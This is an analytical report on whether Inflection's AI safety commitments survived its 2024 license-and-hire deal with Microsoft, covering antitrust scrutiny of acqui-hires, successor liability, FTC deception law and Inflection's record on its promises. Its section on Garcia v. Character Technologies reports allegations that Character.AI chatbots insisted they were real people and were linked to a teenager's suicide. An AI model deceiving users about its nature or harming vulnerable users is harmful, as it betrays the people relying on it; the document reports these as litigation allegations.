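The law firm Torys (2026) explains that the Clayton Act forbids a company to acquire "any part of the assets" of another if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act lets the FTC and the Justice Department review large deals before they close, with a reporting threshold of $133.9 million in 2026. A license-and-hire deal may therefore violate the Clayton Act even if the companies did not have to report it. FTC commissioner Mark Meador made this point in Bloomberg's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026), warning companies against "creative deal structures".

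In January 2025 the FTC published a staff report on the largest cloud companies' AI partnerships and investments (FTC, 2025). A year later its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was beginning to examine "acqui-hires" to make sure companies were not using them to get around merger review (Bloomberg, *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says*, 2026).

On 25 March 2026 the two agencies asked the public how to improve their reporting rules. The FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026) describes a rise in unreported deals that have "the practical effect of eliminating a market participant". Some of these deals combine a license with hiring and leave the start-up "intact but not competitively viable". The agencies asked whether the current rules adequately capture such deals, and were considering changes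 to cover them and certain non-exclusive licenses. None of their 24 questions dealt with safety commitments.

A day later, the FTC's top antitrust official said that these deals appeared designed solely to avoid the reporting requirements, according to *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026). That is a stronger accusation than the CMA made against Microsoft. The CMA found that the deal was a merger in substance, but did not claim in its published text that Microsoft had chosen the structure to escape review.

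The FTC has been slower to change the rules than to criticize the deals. A federal court struck down its expanded reporting form in February 2026, and the older form came back into use the next month. DLA Piper's *Pre-2025 HSR rules to stay in place for now* (2026) reports that the FTC planned to propose revised rules by the end of the year. No proposal appears to have come out by early December. Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026) reports that the US agencies cleared or chose not to challenge a series of large technology and AI deals in the first half of the year.

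Ferguson gave the fullest recent account of the FTC's position in a June 2026 interview with MLex (2026), a regulatory news service. He said the agency had got better at finding out about these deals before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to unwind. He said the companies believed "they don't have to file with us at all", and he was still studying whether the FTC's existing tools were sufficient. He also urged companies to stop looking for clever ways around the law and promised not to hold up legal deals.

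The first clear test may come from the Justice Department. It is investigating whether Nvidia structured its license from Groq, a chip start-up, to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to a September New York Times report relayed in Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). Groq's chief executive and chief operating officer joined Nvidia after the deal. A Chinese-language summary of the Times report, 许's *规避反垄断审查？*, adds that the inquiry began soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025 and could still end without a finding against Nvidia.

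The investigation does not seem to have put Nvidia off such arrangements. According to an August 2026 headline on the same Chinese site, the company plans to pay $6 billion to license models from the start-up Poolside, invest another $1 billion and take on more than 100 employees. The Justice Department could fine Nvidia over the Groq deal but, according to 许, is not expected to undo it. If the deal stands, Groq's former executives would stay at Nvidia even after a finding against the company.

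## Did Inflection's promises pass to Microsoft?

Inflection's safety promises almost certainly did not pass to Microsoft. No public document transfers them. US law sometimes makes one company take on another's obligations, but those rules fit poorly when the first company survives, keeps its property and receives a large payment. But Microsoft had made the same eight White House commitments itself, so the deal mainly put at risk the extra promises Inflection had made in its own name.

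### The wording of the commitments

The text of the White House commitments covers only the companies that made them. Employees who carry out their employer's promise are not personally bound by it, so the Inflection staff who moved to Microsoft did not bring the commitments with them.

The third commitment gives little support to the argument that a promise about a model should follow the model, though it is the best candidate because it concerns model weights, which one company can license to another. The White House only asked each company to guard its own unreleased weights. It set no conditions for sharing them with another company, such as making the recipient accept the same duties. The commitment also applied only to in-scope models, and Inflection probably had none.

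### The contracts between the two companies

The companies could have filled this gap by contract. Microsoft could have agreed to take over Inflection's promises, or Inflection could have licensed its models on the condition that Microsoft test them in a certain way before release.

The CMA's published descriptions of the job offers and related agreements include no safety duty, but the redacted text could contain one. In its description of the license, the CMA redacted something that the agreement "grants" in addition to the use of Inflection's intellectual property. It also redacted a further point about Inflection in its description of the waiver, and three other things that Inflection did at the time of the deal.

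The undisclosed terms probably don't include a safety clause. The missing words about the license follow the verb "grants", so they more likely describe another right for Microsoft than a duty. Both companies would also have had good reason to publicize a safety clause while competition authorities were examining the deal, and neither did.

A later statement from Inflection also suggests that it had not handed its promises over to Microsoft. In FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, written between the November 2024 election and Donald Trump's inauguration, an Inflection spokesperson said that the company's commitments remained. This doesn't rule out that Microsoft had taken on the same promises.

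A hidden clause would also have given the public little protection. Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so Inflection would have had to enforce the clause against Microsoft, which was lending it money and helping to run its systems.

Employment law did not pass the promises to Microsoft either. Under British rules known as TUPE, when a business changes hands, the new owner automatically takes on its employees' contracts and the old employer's duties under them. Microsoft told the CMA that its hiring of Inflection staff was not equivalent to a TUPE transfer. Even if it had been, Microsoft would have taken on duties owed to employees, such as pay, and not promises to the public about testing AI models.

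### Successor liability

A company that buys another company's assets rather than its shares does not normally take on the seller's liabilities. State law governs the exceptions, which are called successor liability. The details vary, but PropertyCasualty360's *Chart Presents State-by-State Policy With Case Citations* (2016) lists four exceptions that many states accept.

| Exception | When the buyer takes on the seller's liabilities | The Inflection deal |
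|---|---|---|
| Express or implied assumption | The buyer agrees to take them on, or acts as though it intends to | No public agreement or conduct of this kind by Microsoft |
| De facto merger | The deal is a merger in substance, usually with the seller's owners becoming owners of the buyer | Inflection carried on, and its investors reportedly received cash |
| Mere continuation | The buyer is really the seller in a new form | Microsoft was already a separate company, and Inflection still existed |
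| Fraud | The purpose of the deal is to escape the seller's obligations | Inflection kept its technology and reportedly received about $650 million |

It is doubtful that the rules apply, because Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and did not buy the company. Hutchinson (2026) explains in *The Rise of the Pracquisition* that in such deals both companies keep essentially the same corporate form and control of the start-up's shares does not change hands. Hutchinson also quotes Inflection's chief operating officer, who called Inflection "a wholly independent company" in which Microsoft had no investment. The claim about investment is hard to reconcile with the CMA's account that Microsoft had taken part in Inflection's fundraising, unless Microsoft had since given up its stake.

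At first, de facto merger seems to be the exception that fits best. Fridman (2026) argues in *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger* that the deal was "an acquisition in all but name". Microsoft took up Inflection's old mission, and the CMA also found continuity between the two.

But the CMA was asking whether the same activity continued, while US courts often look for continuity of ownership. In *Myers v. Putzmeister, Inc.*, an Illinois court cited its earlier ruling that, without such continuity, a buyer of assets is not liable under the de facto merger or mere continuation exceptions. The deal would have met that test only if Inflection's shareholders had become Microsoft shareholders through it. Some of the former Inflection team may have received Microsoft shares as pay, and Hoffman sat on both boards, but neither amounts to exchanging Inflection shares for Microsoft shares.

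Fridman's legal proposal would not change this. Under the proposal, the FTC and the Justice Department would treat a start-up's know-how and business information as assets, so companies would have to report license-and-hire deals before closing them. The Inflection deal would then count as an asset purchase, and liabilities in an asset purchase stay with the seller unless an exception applies.

Courts sometimes look past the structure of a deal. West's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability* describes a case in which two buyers acquired the assets of Hunter Boot USA without taking on its lease. The landlord sued both for the unpaid rent. A lower court dismissed the claim, but an appeals court revived it on the theory that the buyers might be a mere continuation of the old company. *Successor Liability Risks in Asset Purchase Agreements*, by the law firm Taft, warns that buyers face a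 greater risk when the seller has dissolved or cannot meet its liabilities.

The best argument for holding Microsoft responsible is that the deal left Inflection an empty shell. CMM LLP's *Successor Liability in Asset Purchases Under New York Law* explains that a buyer can take on a seller's liabilities by implication as well as in writing. Another law firm, Scarinci Hollenbeck, quotes a New York ruling that courts are more likely to find that a buyer did so by implication when the seller "becomes a mere shell" and its creditors may have no remedy. Fridman also calls what remained of Inflection a shell.

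Inflection still had money, technology and users, though, so a creditor could have sued it and expected payment. It lacked people. A company can have plenty of money and nobody able to red-team a model, and successor liability does little about that because it developed mainly to ensure that creditors and injured people have someone to collect from.

California, where Inflection has its headquarters, recognizes a fifth exception. According to PropertyCasualty360, it applies when a company acquires a manufacturing business and keeps making the same product line with no outward sign of a change in ownership. Pi stayed with Inflection, so Microsoft did not take over a product line in this sense.

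All of these exceptions also assume that the seller has a liability to pass on, such as unpaid rent or compensation for an injury. The White House commitments were voluntary and, as FedScoop notes, did not legally bind companies to specific goals. If nobody could sue Inflection for skipping a red-teaming exercise, there was no liability for Microsoft to inherit. At most, a successor could become liable for a wrong Inflection had already committed, such as deceiving its users. It might have to pay for that deception, but it would not have to carry out Inflection's safety program.

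### Deception law and the WhatsApp letter

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, can give a voluntary promise some legal force. If a company breaks a public promise, the FTC can argue that it misled consumers. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken privacy promises. The resulting order required it to get users' clear consent before making changes that overrode their privacy settings.

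In April 2014 the FTC applied this reasoning to a takeover. Facebook was about to buy the messaging service WhatsApp, which had promised to collect and share only limited data about its users. Jessica Rich, the director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, wrote to both companies that WhatsApp had to keep honoring these promises "regardless of the acquisition". The FTC said that if WhatsApp failed to do so, both companies could be violating section 5, and Facebook might also be violating the 2011 order.

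Rich also told the companies to get clear consent before materially changing how they used data already collected from WhatsApp's users. For data collected later, she only recommended letting people opt out of changes.

Inflection's case closely resembles WhatsApp's. The law firm Hunton quotes Rich's observation that WhatsApp's promises went beyond what Facebook promised its own users. Inflection's promises likewise went beyond the eight commitments it shared with Microsoft. In both cases, a larger company was taking over the work of a smaller one that had made stronger promises, and the FTC insisted that WhatsApp's promises continue to apply.

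But the letter depended on facts that the Inflection deal lacked. Facebook was buying WhatsApp itself, so it would control the company that had made the promises, along with its product, its users and their data. Inflection retained all of these in its deal with Microsoft. Pi's users still had an agreement with the company that had made them promises, and Microsoft had no say over whether Inflection kept those promises.

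Facebook had also told the public, as WhatsApp had, that WhatsApp would keep its privacy practices after the purchase, so changing those practices would have meant Facebook breaking its own word. Microsoft does not appear to have said publicly that it would honor Inflection's safety promises.

WhatsApp's promises also concerned personal data that users had given it in reliance on its policy, and that data still existed after the sale. By contrast, the FTC would normally have to show that a misleading claim was likely to affect consumers' decisions, and probably few people chose Pi because Inflection promised to red-team its models. The letter was only a warning from a senior official, not a court ruling, so it gives some idea of how the FTC might argue a case but does not establish that the FTC would win.

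Section 5 is therefore more useful against the remaining Inflection than against Microsoft. The FTC could most easily test claims about current practice. If a company advertises a safety team that monitors its models around the clock, and most of that team has left, the FTC can compare the claim with the facts. The White House commitments would be harder to test because they are more loosely worded.

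### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A person harmed by a start-up's product might also sue the larger company directly, without relying on any promise. The closest test involved Google and Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters.

The most detailed public account is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida on whether the case could go ahead. At that stage, a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. Everything below about Google's conduct before the deal is therefore an allegation that no court has tested.

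Google made a license-and-hire deal like Microsoft's with Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, at about four times the reported price. The company's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational AI model called LaMDA. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and founded Character Technologies. In the $2.7 billion deal, which the company announced on 2 August 2024, Google took a non-exclusive license to its language model, rehired both founders and hired several other key employees.

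Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and died by suicide in February 2024, about five months before the Google deal. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. In May 2025 the court dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let the others continue. It gave separate attention to three theories about Google:

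- **Component-part manufacturer.** A company that supplies part of a product can be liable if the part is defective, or if the company substantially helped to build it into a product that became defective as a result. Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI began at Google, and that Google contributed technology and the computing power the app needed. The court noted that merely using technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not have been enough.
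- **Aiding and abetting.** This requires actual knowledge of someone else's wrongdoing and substantial help with it. For knowledge, the court relied on warnings by Google's own employees about LaMDA. For help, it relied on cloud services that Google had allegedly tailored to Character Technologies' needs.
- **Unjust enrichment.** This applies when a company unfairly keeps a benefit it received from someone else. Garcia alleged that Google had access to users' data, including Sewell's.

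The facts behind the first two theories predate the hiring deal. The warnings about LaMDA date from when the founders still worked at Google, and the cloud partnership began in May 2023. The order gives no date for Google's alleged access to user data. Garcia also argued that Google benefited from access to models trained on that data, which is much closer to what a license provides. The court rejected this argument because the benefit was too indirect.

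The deal mattered only in a dispute over whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over the two founders. Garcia alleged that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and then returned to Google, leaving behind "a shell of a company". The court thought this might conceivably justify treating the founders and the company as one. It let Garcia gather evidence on the point and let the founders renew their objection after 90 days.

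Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. A spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app. The law professor Eric Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the finding on Google's knowledge rested on concerns from 2021. The court could not yet consider any evidence that Google had since fixed the problems, or believed that Character.AI had, but Goldman thought such evidence could change the result later in the case.

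JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave them 90 days to complete the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Clare Duffy of CNN reported that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, that the defendants had also settled four other cases, and that the terms were not immediately available. No trial or appeal tested the theories against Google, so other courts may take a different view.

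Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive attributed the filing partly to legal and regulatory "headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) shows that the company sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims.

Microsoft's position is stronger than Google's was in Garcia's case. Nothing public suggests that Inflection's models began at Microsoft, and Inflection built its computing cluster with help from NVIDIA and CoreWeave. Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money, but Garcia's case depended on much closer technical involvement by Google.

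The transition services agreement may have exposed Microsoft to liability. If Pi had harmed someone while the former Inflection team was still giving engineering support, a plaintiff could have argued that Microsoft was providing substantial help and that its staff knew the product's flaws better than anyone. That argument would be closer to *Garcia* than one based on the license alone.

Such a claim would still not transfer Inflection's promises. Garcia didn't need to show that Google had broken a safety commitment, and a company that had never made one could face the same suit. The court also let a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices law go ahead, but that claim concerned chatbots that insisted they were real people, not the company's pledges. Liability for harm gives companies a reason to be careful, but it would not make Microsoft publish a safety report or open a bug bounty that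 Inflection had promised.

### Microsoft's own commitments

The strongest counterargument is that the shared commitments did not need to transfer, because Microsoft was one of the seven companies that made them in July 2023, with the same scope clause. The former Inflection team joined a company that had already promised red-teaming, information sharing, protection of model weights and the other shared measures, so only the promises Inflection had made on its own could be lost.

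This is largely right, so some of the worry about the deal is misplaced. The team moved from one company with White House commitments to another. But Inflection's promises were stronger than Microsoft's in several places.

| What Inflection promised or described | Closest commitment Microsoft had also made | What Microsoft's commitment left out |
|---|---|---|
| To red-team everything | A detailed testing regime for major releases of in-scope models | Detailed testing of models behind the frontier |
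| A safety team, independent of product staff, that could delay a launch | Empowering trust and safety teams | Independence and the power to delay |
| Safety documentation with each new model | Public reports on significant in-scope models | Documentation for all other models |
| Research on the psychological and social effects of personal AI | Research on societal risks | Any specific work on AI companions |

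The last row may matter most, because Microsoft hired the team to work on consumer AI. Microsoft's White House commitments included no specific promise to study how AI companions affect their users, although the people with the most relevant experience now worked at Microsoft. Microsoft's own safety rules may have covered some of these gaps.

Inflection apparently missed its bug bounty deadline, which gives some reason to think it would not have kept its promises anyway. If so, the loss was smaller than the table suggests. But Inflection said its safety team already had the power to delay a launch, so the disappearance of that power would have been a real loss.

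The reply also works only because Microsoft happened to be a signatory. Amazon, Google and Meta had made the July commitments too, so the reply has some force for their deals. A company that had made no commitments could have hired the same team on the same terms without taking on any safety duties under the White House text.

### Who could enforce the commitments now

Nobody can enforce the White House commitments as such, and the Biden administration left office in January 2025. Before then, FedScoop asked all 16 signatories whether they would keep the commitments. Besides Inflection, Scale AI said it intended to follow through, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. Several others spoke more generally about responsible AI or working with the government. Microsoft declined to comment.

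Microsoft's silence didn't cancel its commitments, but it weakens the argument that they made up for the loss of Inflection's. Microsoft, where the former Inflection team now worked, would not say publicly whether it still stood by the promises both companies had made. Inflection, which had lost the team, said it did.

Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that Trump would not honor the commitments in full and that companies would face less federal pressure. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep investing in many of the same areas even if the commitments disappeared. Both could be right, because companies had their own reasons for doing much of this work.

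The FTC could still bring a deception case against a signatory that misled consumers about its safety practices, and state attorneys general could do the same under their own consumer laws. Either case would be against the company that made the misleading claim.

The commitments could also have expired, since the companies meant them to last only until similar regulations came into force. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an analysis of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, reports that California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, was already in force by then with its own definitions and penalties. OpenAI wanted Congress to turn this and similar laws from New York and Illinois into a national framework that would override the state versions. A White House executive order from the same week as the proposal relied on voluntary cooperation.

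If any law has ended some of the commitments, it is most likely SB 53. Its disclosure requirements, which Khan describes as a possible model for federal transparency rules, overlap with the promise of public reporting. If each commitment can expire separately, that one may have ended for the companies SB 53 covers.

The case that all eight commitments have ended is much weaker. SB 53 is a single state's law, and the commitments also cover bias, privacy, labels for AI-made content and the use of AI against problems such as cancer. Khan observes that OpenAI's proposal, which builds on the state laws, concentrates on catastrophic risks and leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud. A law confined to catastrophic risks would not cover substantially the same issues as the 2023 text.

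OpenAI does not seem to think the commitments have lapsed. Its proposal lists "White House voluntary commitments", most likely the 2023 ones, among the existing building blocks for a federal framework. Khan adds that these building blocks do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, which is another reason to doubt that one has replaced another.

The commitments are therefore probably still formally in effect for both Inflection and Microsoft. A broad federal law would be a much stronger reason to consider them over, but Congress does not appear to have passed one by early December 2026.

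## What did the remaining Inflection do about its promises?

The remaining Inflection said its safety promises still stood, and it made new ones in May 2024, but it published very little evidence that it was keeping them. It appears to have broken the clearest new promise, which was to publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025. Most of the White House commitments that an outsider could check had nothing left to apply to, because Inflection stopped building frontier models.

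Sean White, the new chief executive, spent 2024 turning the company towards business customers. Tech Brew's *Inflection’s CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025) says he focused more on practical business uses and less on chasing superintelligence. While Inflection announced this shift in stages, it continued to sign and reaffirm promises written for frontier AI companies.

### The Seoul commitments

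On 21 May 2024, two months after the Microsoft deal, 16 companies, including Inflection and Microsoft, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Wang and colleagues summarize the eight commitments as covering risk management, accountability and transparency.

Each company that signed agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to explain how it would keep its models below them. If it could not keep a model below them, it promised not to develop or release that model. It also promised to give people responsibility and resources for this work, to be open about it, and to explain how outsiders such as governments were involved.

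The companies agreed to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The White House commitments had not required Inflection to produce a specific document by a set date.

Inflection does not appear to have published a framework, either by the deadline or since. Wang and colleagues, whose search ended on 31 December 2024, do not cite one among Inflection's documents. Less than four weeks before the Paris summit, Inflection described its safety work to the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, without mentioning the Seoul commitments or a framework. The center had not asked about them, but Google mentioned both its Seoul signature and its own framework in its response to the same request.

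Inflection's October 2023 policy on frontier safety set no capability thresholds, which are the core of what the Seoul commitments required. Any argument Inflection might have made that the policy already served as a framework would therefore have been weak.

A better excuse is that Inflection no longer had any frontier models. The Seoul text defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and the framework was meant to show how a company handled such models. By February 2025 Inflection could reasonably have said that it had nothing to report. It does not seem to have said so publicly, though a single paragraph would have been enough. The staff departures cannot explain why Inflection failed to do what it had promised, because it signed the Seoul commitments after losing almost all its staff.

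### What Inflection said in 2024

In July 2024, a year after the White House announcement, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories what they had done about each commitment. Wang and colleagues report that six answered and Inflection did not. This is weak evidence about Inflection's safety work, since a small company four months into new management could easily miss a journalist's request. Still, that year's most thorough press review of the commitments included no account from Inflection.

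The cap on free use of Pi followed in August. White told Axios he thought Inflection could meaningfully reduce its use of computer chips without affecting many users (*Inflection caps its Pi chatbot amid enterprise pivot*, 2024). He said some people were sending "many, many messages a minute" for hours at a time. Inflection also supported a new tool for exporting chatbot conversations, which it hoped would become an industry standard.

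In 2023 Inflection had said it planned to publish research on the psychological and social effects of personal AI. Heavy users, who talk to a companion chatbot for hours, would be an obvious group to study. White mentioned them in connection with the demand on Inflection's chips. A cap may have reduced any harm to them, but it did not show whether there was any.

In October Inflection launched Inflection 3.0 for business customers, and in November it said it had stopped competing to build next-generation models. That same month, a spokesperson told FedScoop that the company's White House commitments remained and that Inflection would be "active participants in the forefront of safe and responsible AI".

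Inflection's November statement that its commitments remained meant less because the company had just said it would not try to build a model beyond the frontier. The model-specific promises covered only such models, so most of the commitments now required nothing of Inflection, and it could truthfully say they remained. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told FedScoop that the commitments were broad and not "game-changing" even for companies still at the frontier.

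### How Inflection scored

Wang and colleagues' study is the only systematic attempt to check Inflection's record. The researchers scored companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, giving a point for each one where a company's own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the White House text described. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

Inflection received 11 points out of 30, or 36.7%. The first seven signatories, including Inflection, averaged 69.0%, and the other six averaged about 74%. Four companies that joined in September 2023 (Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI) tied with Inflection, and only Apple, which joined in July 2024, scored lower.

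The final version of the study gives Google and Microsoft lower scores than a longer version does in its text, but Inflection's score is the same in both. The longer version has an appendix with the reason and source for every point:

| Commitment | Inflection's score | What earned the points | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 0 of 3 (0%) | Nothing | None sufficient |
| 2. Information sharing | 1 of 4 (25%) | Joining the US AI Safety Institute Consortium | Government membership list, 2024 |
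| 3. Security of model weights | 0 of 3 (0%) | Nothing | None sufficient |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 1 of 2 (50%) | A closed bug bounty pilot | October 2023 policy |
| 5. Labels for AI-made content | 4 of 4 (100%) | Default points, because its main models made no audio or images | None needed |
| 6. Public reporting | 3 of 7 (43%) | Describing capabilities, known limitations and prohibited uses | Developer documentation, October 2023 policy and terms of service |
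| 7. Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 (50%) | The safety team's authority, and work with Thorn to protect children | October 2023 policy, plus a 2024 Thorn document for the second point |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 (0%) | Nothing | None |

Four of the 11 points were automatic. Of the other seven, the points for the bug bounty, known limitations, the safety team and child protection rest at least partly on the October 2023 policy, which Inflection published five months before its staff left. The only point that clearly rests on something the remaining Inflection produced is the one for describing capabilities, which all 16 companies received.

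Inflection's point for its safety team is the most doubtful. Only Google and Inflection received this point, and even OpenAI, the highest scorer overall, did not. Wang and colleagues gave it to companies that named a trust and safety team and showed that the team had enough resources and authority. They wrote, in the present tense, that Inflection's safety team "is authorized to block malicious actors". Their evidence was a description dating from 14 months before the study's cut-off, and Inflection had since lost almost all its staff. The new management may have given a new team the same authority, but the cited document cannot show that.

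The point for known limitations has a similar problem. To earn it, a company's stated limitations had to be specific to its flagship model at the end of 2024, but Inflection's October 2023 policy came out before Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 and Inflection 3.0. The appendix attributes the limitations to Inflection's "documentation", so the researchers may have meant the newer developer documentation and cited the wrong source. The child protection point is better supported, because the Thorn document dates from 2024.

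Without the four points that depend on the old policy, Inflection would have scored 7 out of 30, or 23%. This is a lower bound, since the company may have continued some of those practices without writing about them again.

The study could also understate what Inflection did. Inflection scored zero for red-teaming, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it described having an internal safety team stress-test its models and commissioning outside experts. They gave no points because the company did not show that the tests covered the required risks and said little about what the outside experts did. On weight security, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, and some may have withheld details for security reasons.

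Wang and colleagues point out that only the sixth commitment required companies to publish anything about what they had done. They argue that it is still fair to judge companies on public evidence, since the promises were public and the companies say they support transparency. Public evidence is a reasonable way to judge openness, but it cannot establish that a company broke a promise it could have kept in private. The yes-or-no scoring also gives no credit for partial work.

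The wording of the July commitments probably covered none of Inflection's models, so its scores of zero on red-teaming and model-weight security reflect a lack of evidence of good practice rather than broken commitments.

### The reply to the Brennan Center

On 18 December 2024, the Brennan Center asked Inflection for a statement on its progress for a report planned for February 2025. This time Inflection answered, on 16 January, the day of the deadline. The center released the companies' replies as a single file of emails, which opens with Schrantz's (2025) email for Amazon, headed *Request for Amazon statement on AI voluntary commitments before January 16th*.

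The center had also asked about a second set of promises, an accord on deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections that Inflection had signed at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, a month before the Microsoft deal. The center had found no material from Inflection on either set of promises, although it had found written answers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft to a senator's letter about the election accord. Its search was not very thorough, since it missed Inflection's 2023 blog post on the White House commitments. Inflection's reply did not mention the election accord.

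Inflection responded to each of the eight White House commitments. It used the wording of the White House's short press summary, which has no scope clause, and never argued that a commitment did not apply to it. Palantir, by contrast, told the center that developing foundation models was not a core part of its business, and explained what this meant for each commitment. A similar explanation from Inflection would have been more informative than the list of practices it gave.

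Some of those practices had not been public before. Inflection said it encrypted its model weights and limited access to authorized staff who had passed additional background checks. It also said it worked with HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, on a bug bounty program that covered its AI features. If that is accurate, the program grew beyond the closed pilot of 2023, although Inflection did not say when it launched or whether it was open to everyone.

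Inflection also mentioned publicly releasing a safety benchmark, a set of test questions for measuring how safely a model behaves, but did not name it. Wang and colleagues had not listed one, so they may have missed it, or Inflection may have released it later.

Inflection seems to have gone backwards on outside testing. In 2023 it said it worked with outside experts on red-teaming. In January 2025 it told the center that it was "exploring ways to involve independent expert teams", which might include hiring security researchers and academics. But in the same answer it also listed "independent audits" among the things that already shaped its safety work. The two 2025 statements are hard to reconcile, and the more cautious one is more believable because it admits a gap.

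Public reporting was still only a plan. In its reply, Inflection wrote that it intended to publish regular reports and technical papers on its systems' capabilities, limitations and intended uses. It had called a technical safety paper "forthcoming" eighteen months earlier. The next paragraph of the reply, however, describes in the present tense how Inflection includes test findings in "these reports".

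The remaining answers contained little that anyone could check:

- **Watermarking.** Inflection admitted that it had no formal system and said it was studying several methods, although this commitment barely applied to it.
- **Societal risks.** It said its researchers worked to reduce bias and that it often collaborated with advocacy groups, none of which it named. It did not mention the effects of companion chatbots on their users.
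- **Society's greatest challenges.** It named no project, and wrote about how it would assess one before committing significant resources.

Inflection also said it had "dedicated AI safety teams". This is the only direct evidence that the remaining company had any safety staff. Inflection did not say how many people were on these teams, or whether they were independent of the product teams or could delay a launch, as it had said of the old team in 2023. It also did not mention the Microsoft deal in its reply, so a reader would not have learned that the company had replaced nearly all its employees since making the promises.

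Nobody outside Inflection seems to have checked the claims in its reply, and the company had an interest in looking responsible. If Inflection had published them before the cut-off, Wang and colleagues might have given it around four more points, for encryption, limited access to weights, the wider bug bounty and the benchmark. That would have raised its score to 50%, still well below the average for the first seven signatories.

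### Which promises Inflection broke

By early 2025, Inflection had kept a few of its promises and broken some, and many others no longer applied to anything it was doing.

| Promise | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier safety framework by February 2025 (Seoul) | Broken, on the public evidence | No framework appeared, and Inflection gave no public reason |
| Provide safety documentation with each new model (Inflection's own) | Apparently broken | No public safety evaluations for Inflection-2.5 or Inflection 3.0 |
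| Publish a technical safety paper (Inflection's own) | Not kept by January 2025 | Such papers were still only a plan |
| Open a public bug bounty by the end of 2023 (Inflection's own) | Late at best | Inflection described a wider program in January 2025 |
| Join a forum on AI safety (White House) | Kept | Inflection joined a US government consortium |
| Detailed testing, weight security, bounties and public reports for in-scope models (White House) | Nothing to apply to | Inflection had no model beyond the frontier |
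| Watermarks for audio and images (White House) | Nothing to apply to | Its main models made neither |
| Support work on society's greatest challenges (White House) | Probably broken | Neither Inflection nor Wang and colleagues identified any such work |

The missing safety documentation is a more serious failure than the missing Seoul framework, even though only the framework had a deadline. The framework would have been a plan for handling catastrophic risks from frontier models, which Inflection had stopped building, so it would have done little for the company's users. But Inflection 3.0's customers could have used information about how it behaved under testing. Wang and colleagues found that the developer documentation for that generation showed what the model could do, through example prompts and responses, but included nothing on safety testing or societal risks.

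Inflection may have given safety documents to business customers privately, but that would have only partly met its promise, which also included informing the public.

Inflection's own promise to "challenge and red-team everything" is harder to judge. The company told the Brennan Center that it red-teamed products internally before releasing them. No published results confirm or contradict this.

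The promises that had nothing to apply to are not evidence of bad faith. A company may decide to stop competing in an expensive field, and one that builds less powerful models creates less of the danger the scope clause addressed. But these promises should not count in Inflection's favor either. The four points it received by default for watermarking made up more than a third of its score. Without them, it had 7 of the remaining 26 points, or 27%.

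### Return to consumers in 2026

Inflection changed direction in 2026, which could make promises that had nothing to apply to relevant again. Renascence's *Inflection AI relaunches with Pi Journeys after Microsoft exit* (17 August 2026) reports that the company had returned to the consumer market with a companion product. VentureBeat's *Inflection AI returns to consumer market with Pi Journeys after Microsoft upheaval* describes Pi Journeys as experimental and part of a new effort called Inflection AI Labs.

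Pi Journeys is meant to adapt to the stages of a person's life and to act as a kind of memory aid for their relationships. White argues that current AI assistants are too transactional and neglect people's need for support in their relationships. On its website, Inflection AI says it builds "human-centered AI" that, among other things, "brings you closer to the people in your life".

This is a return to the founders' original idea of a personal AI. It does not seem to bring back the promises about frontier models, because nothing suggests that Inflection has resumed building them. It is unclear which model Pi Journeys uses, or what safety testing or documentation came with it.

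Pi Journeys makes Inflection's 2023 research plan relevant again. Critics worry that AI companions make people lonelier. According to VentureBeat, Inflection's answer is that an AI with structured knowledge of someone's relationships can encourage them to connect with other people. Inflection could test this by measuring whether people who use Pi Journeys see more or less of their friends and family. It does not appear to have published the research it planned for early 2024, so the main support for the claim is the company's own account of how the product should work.

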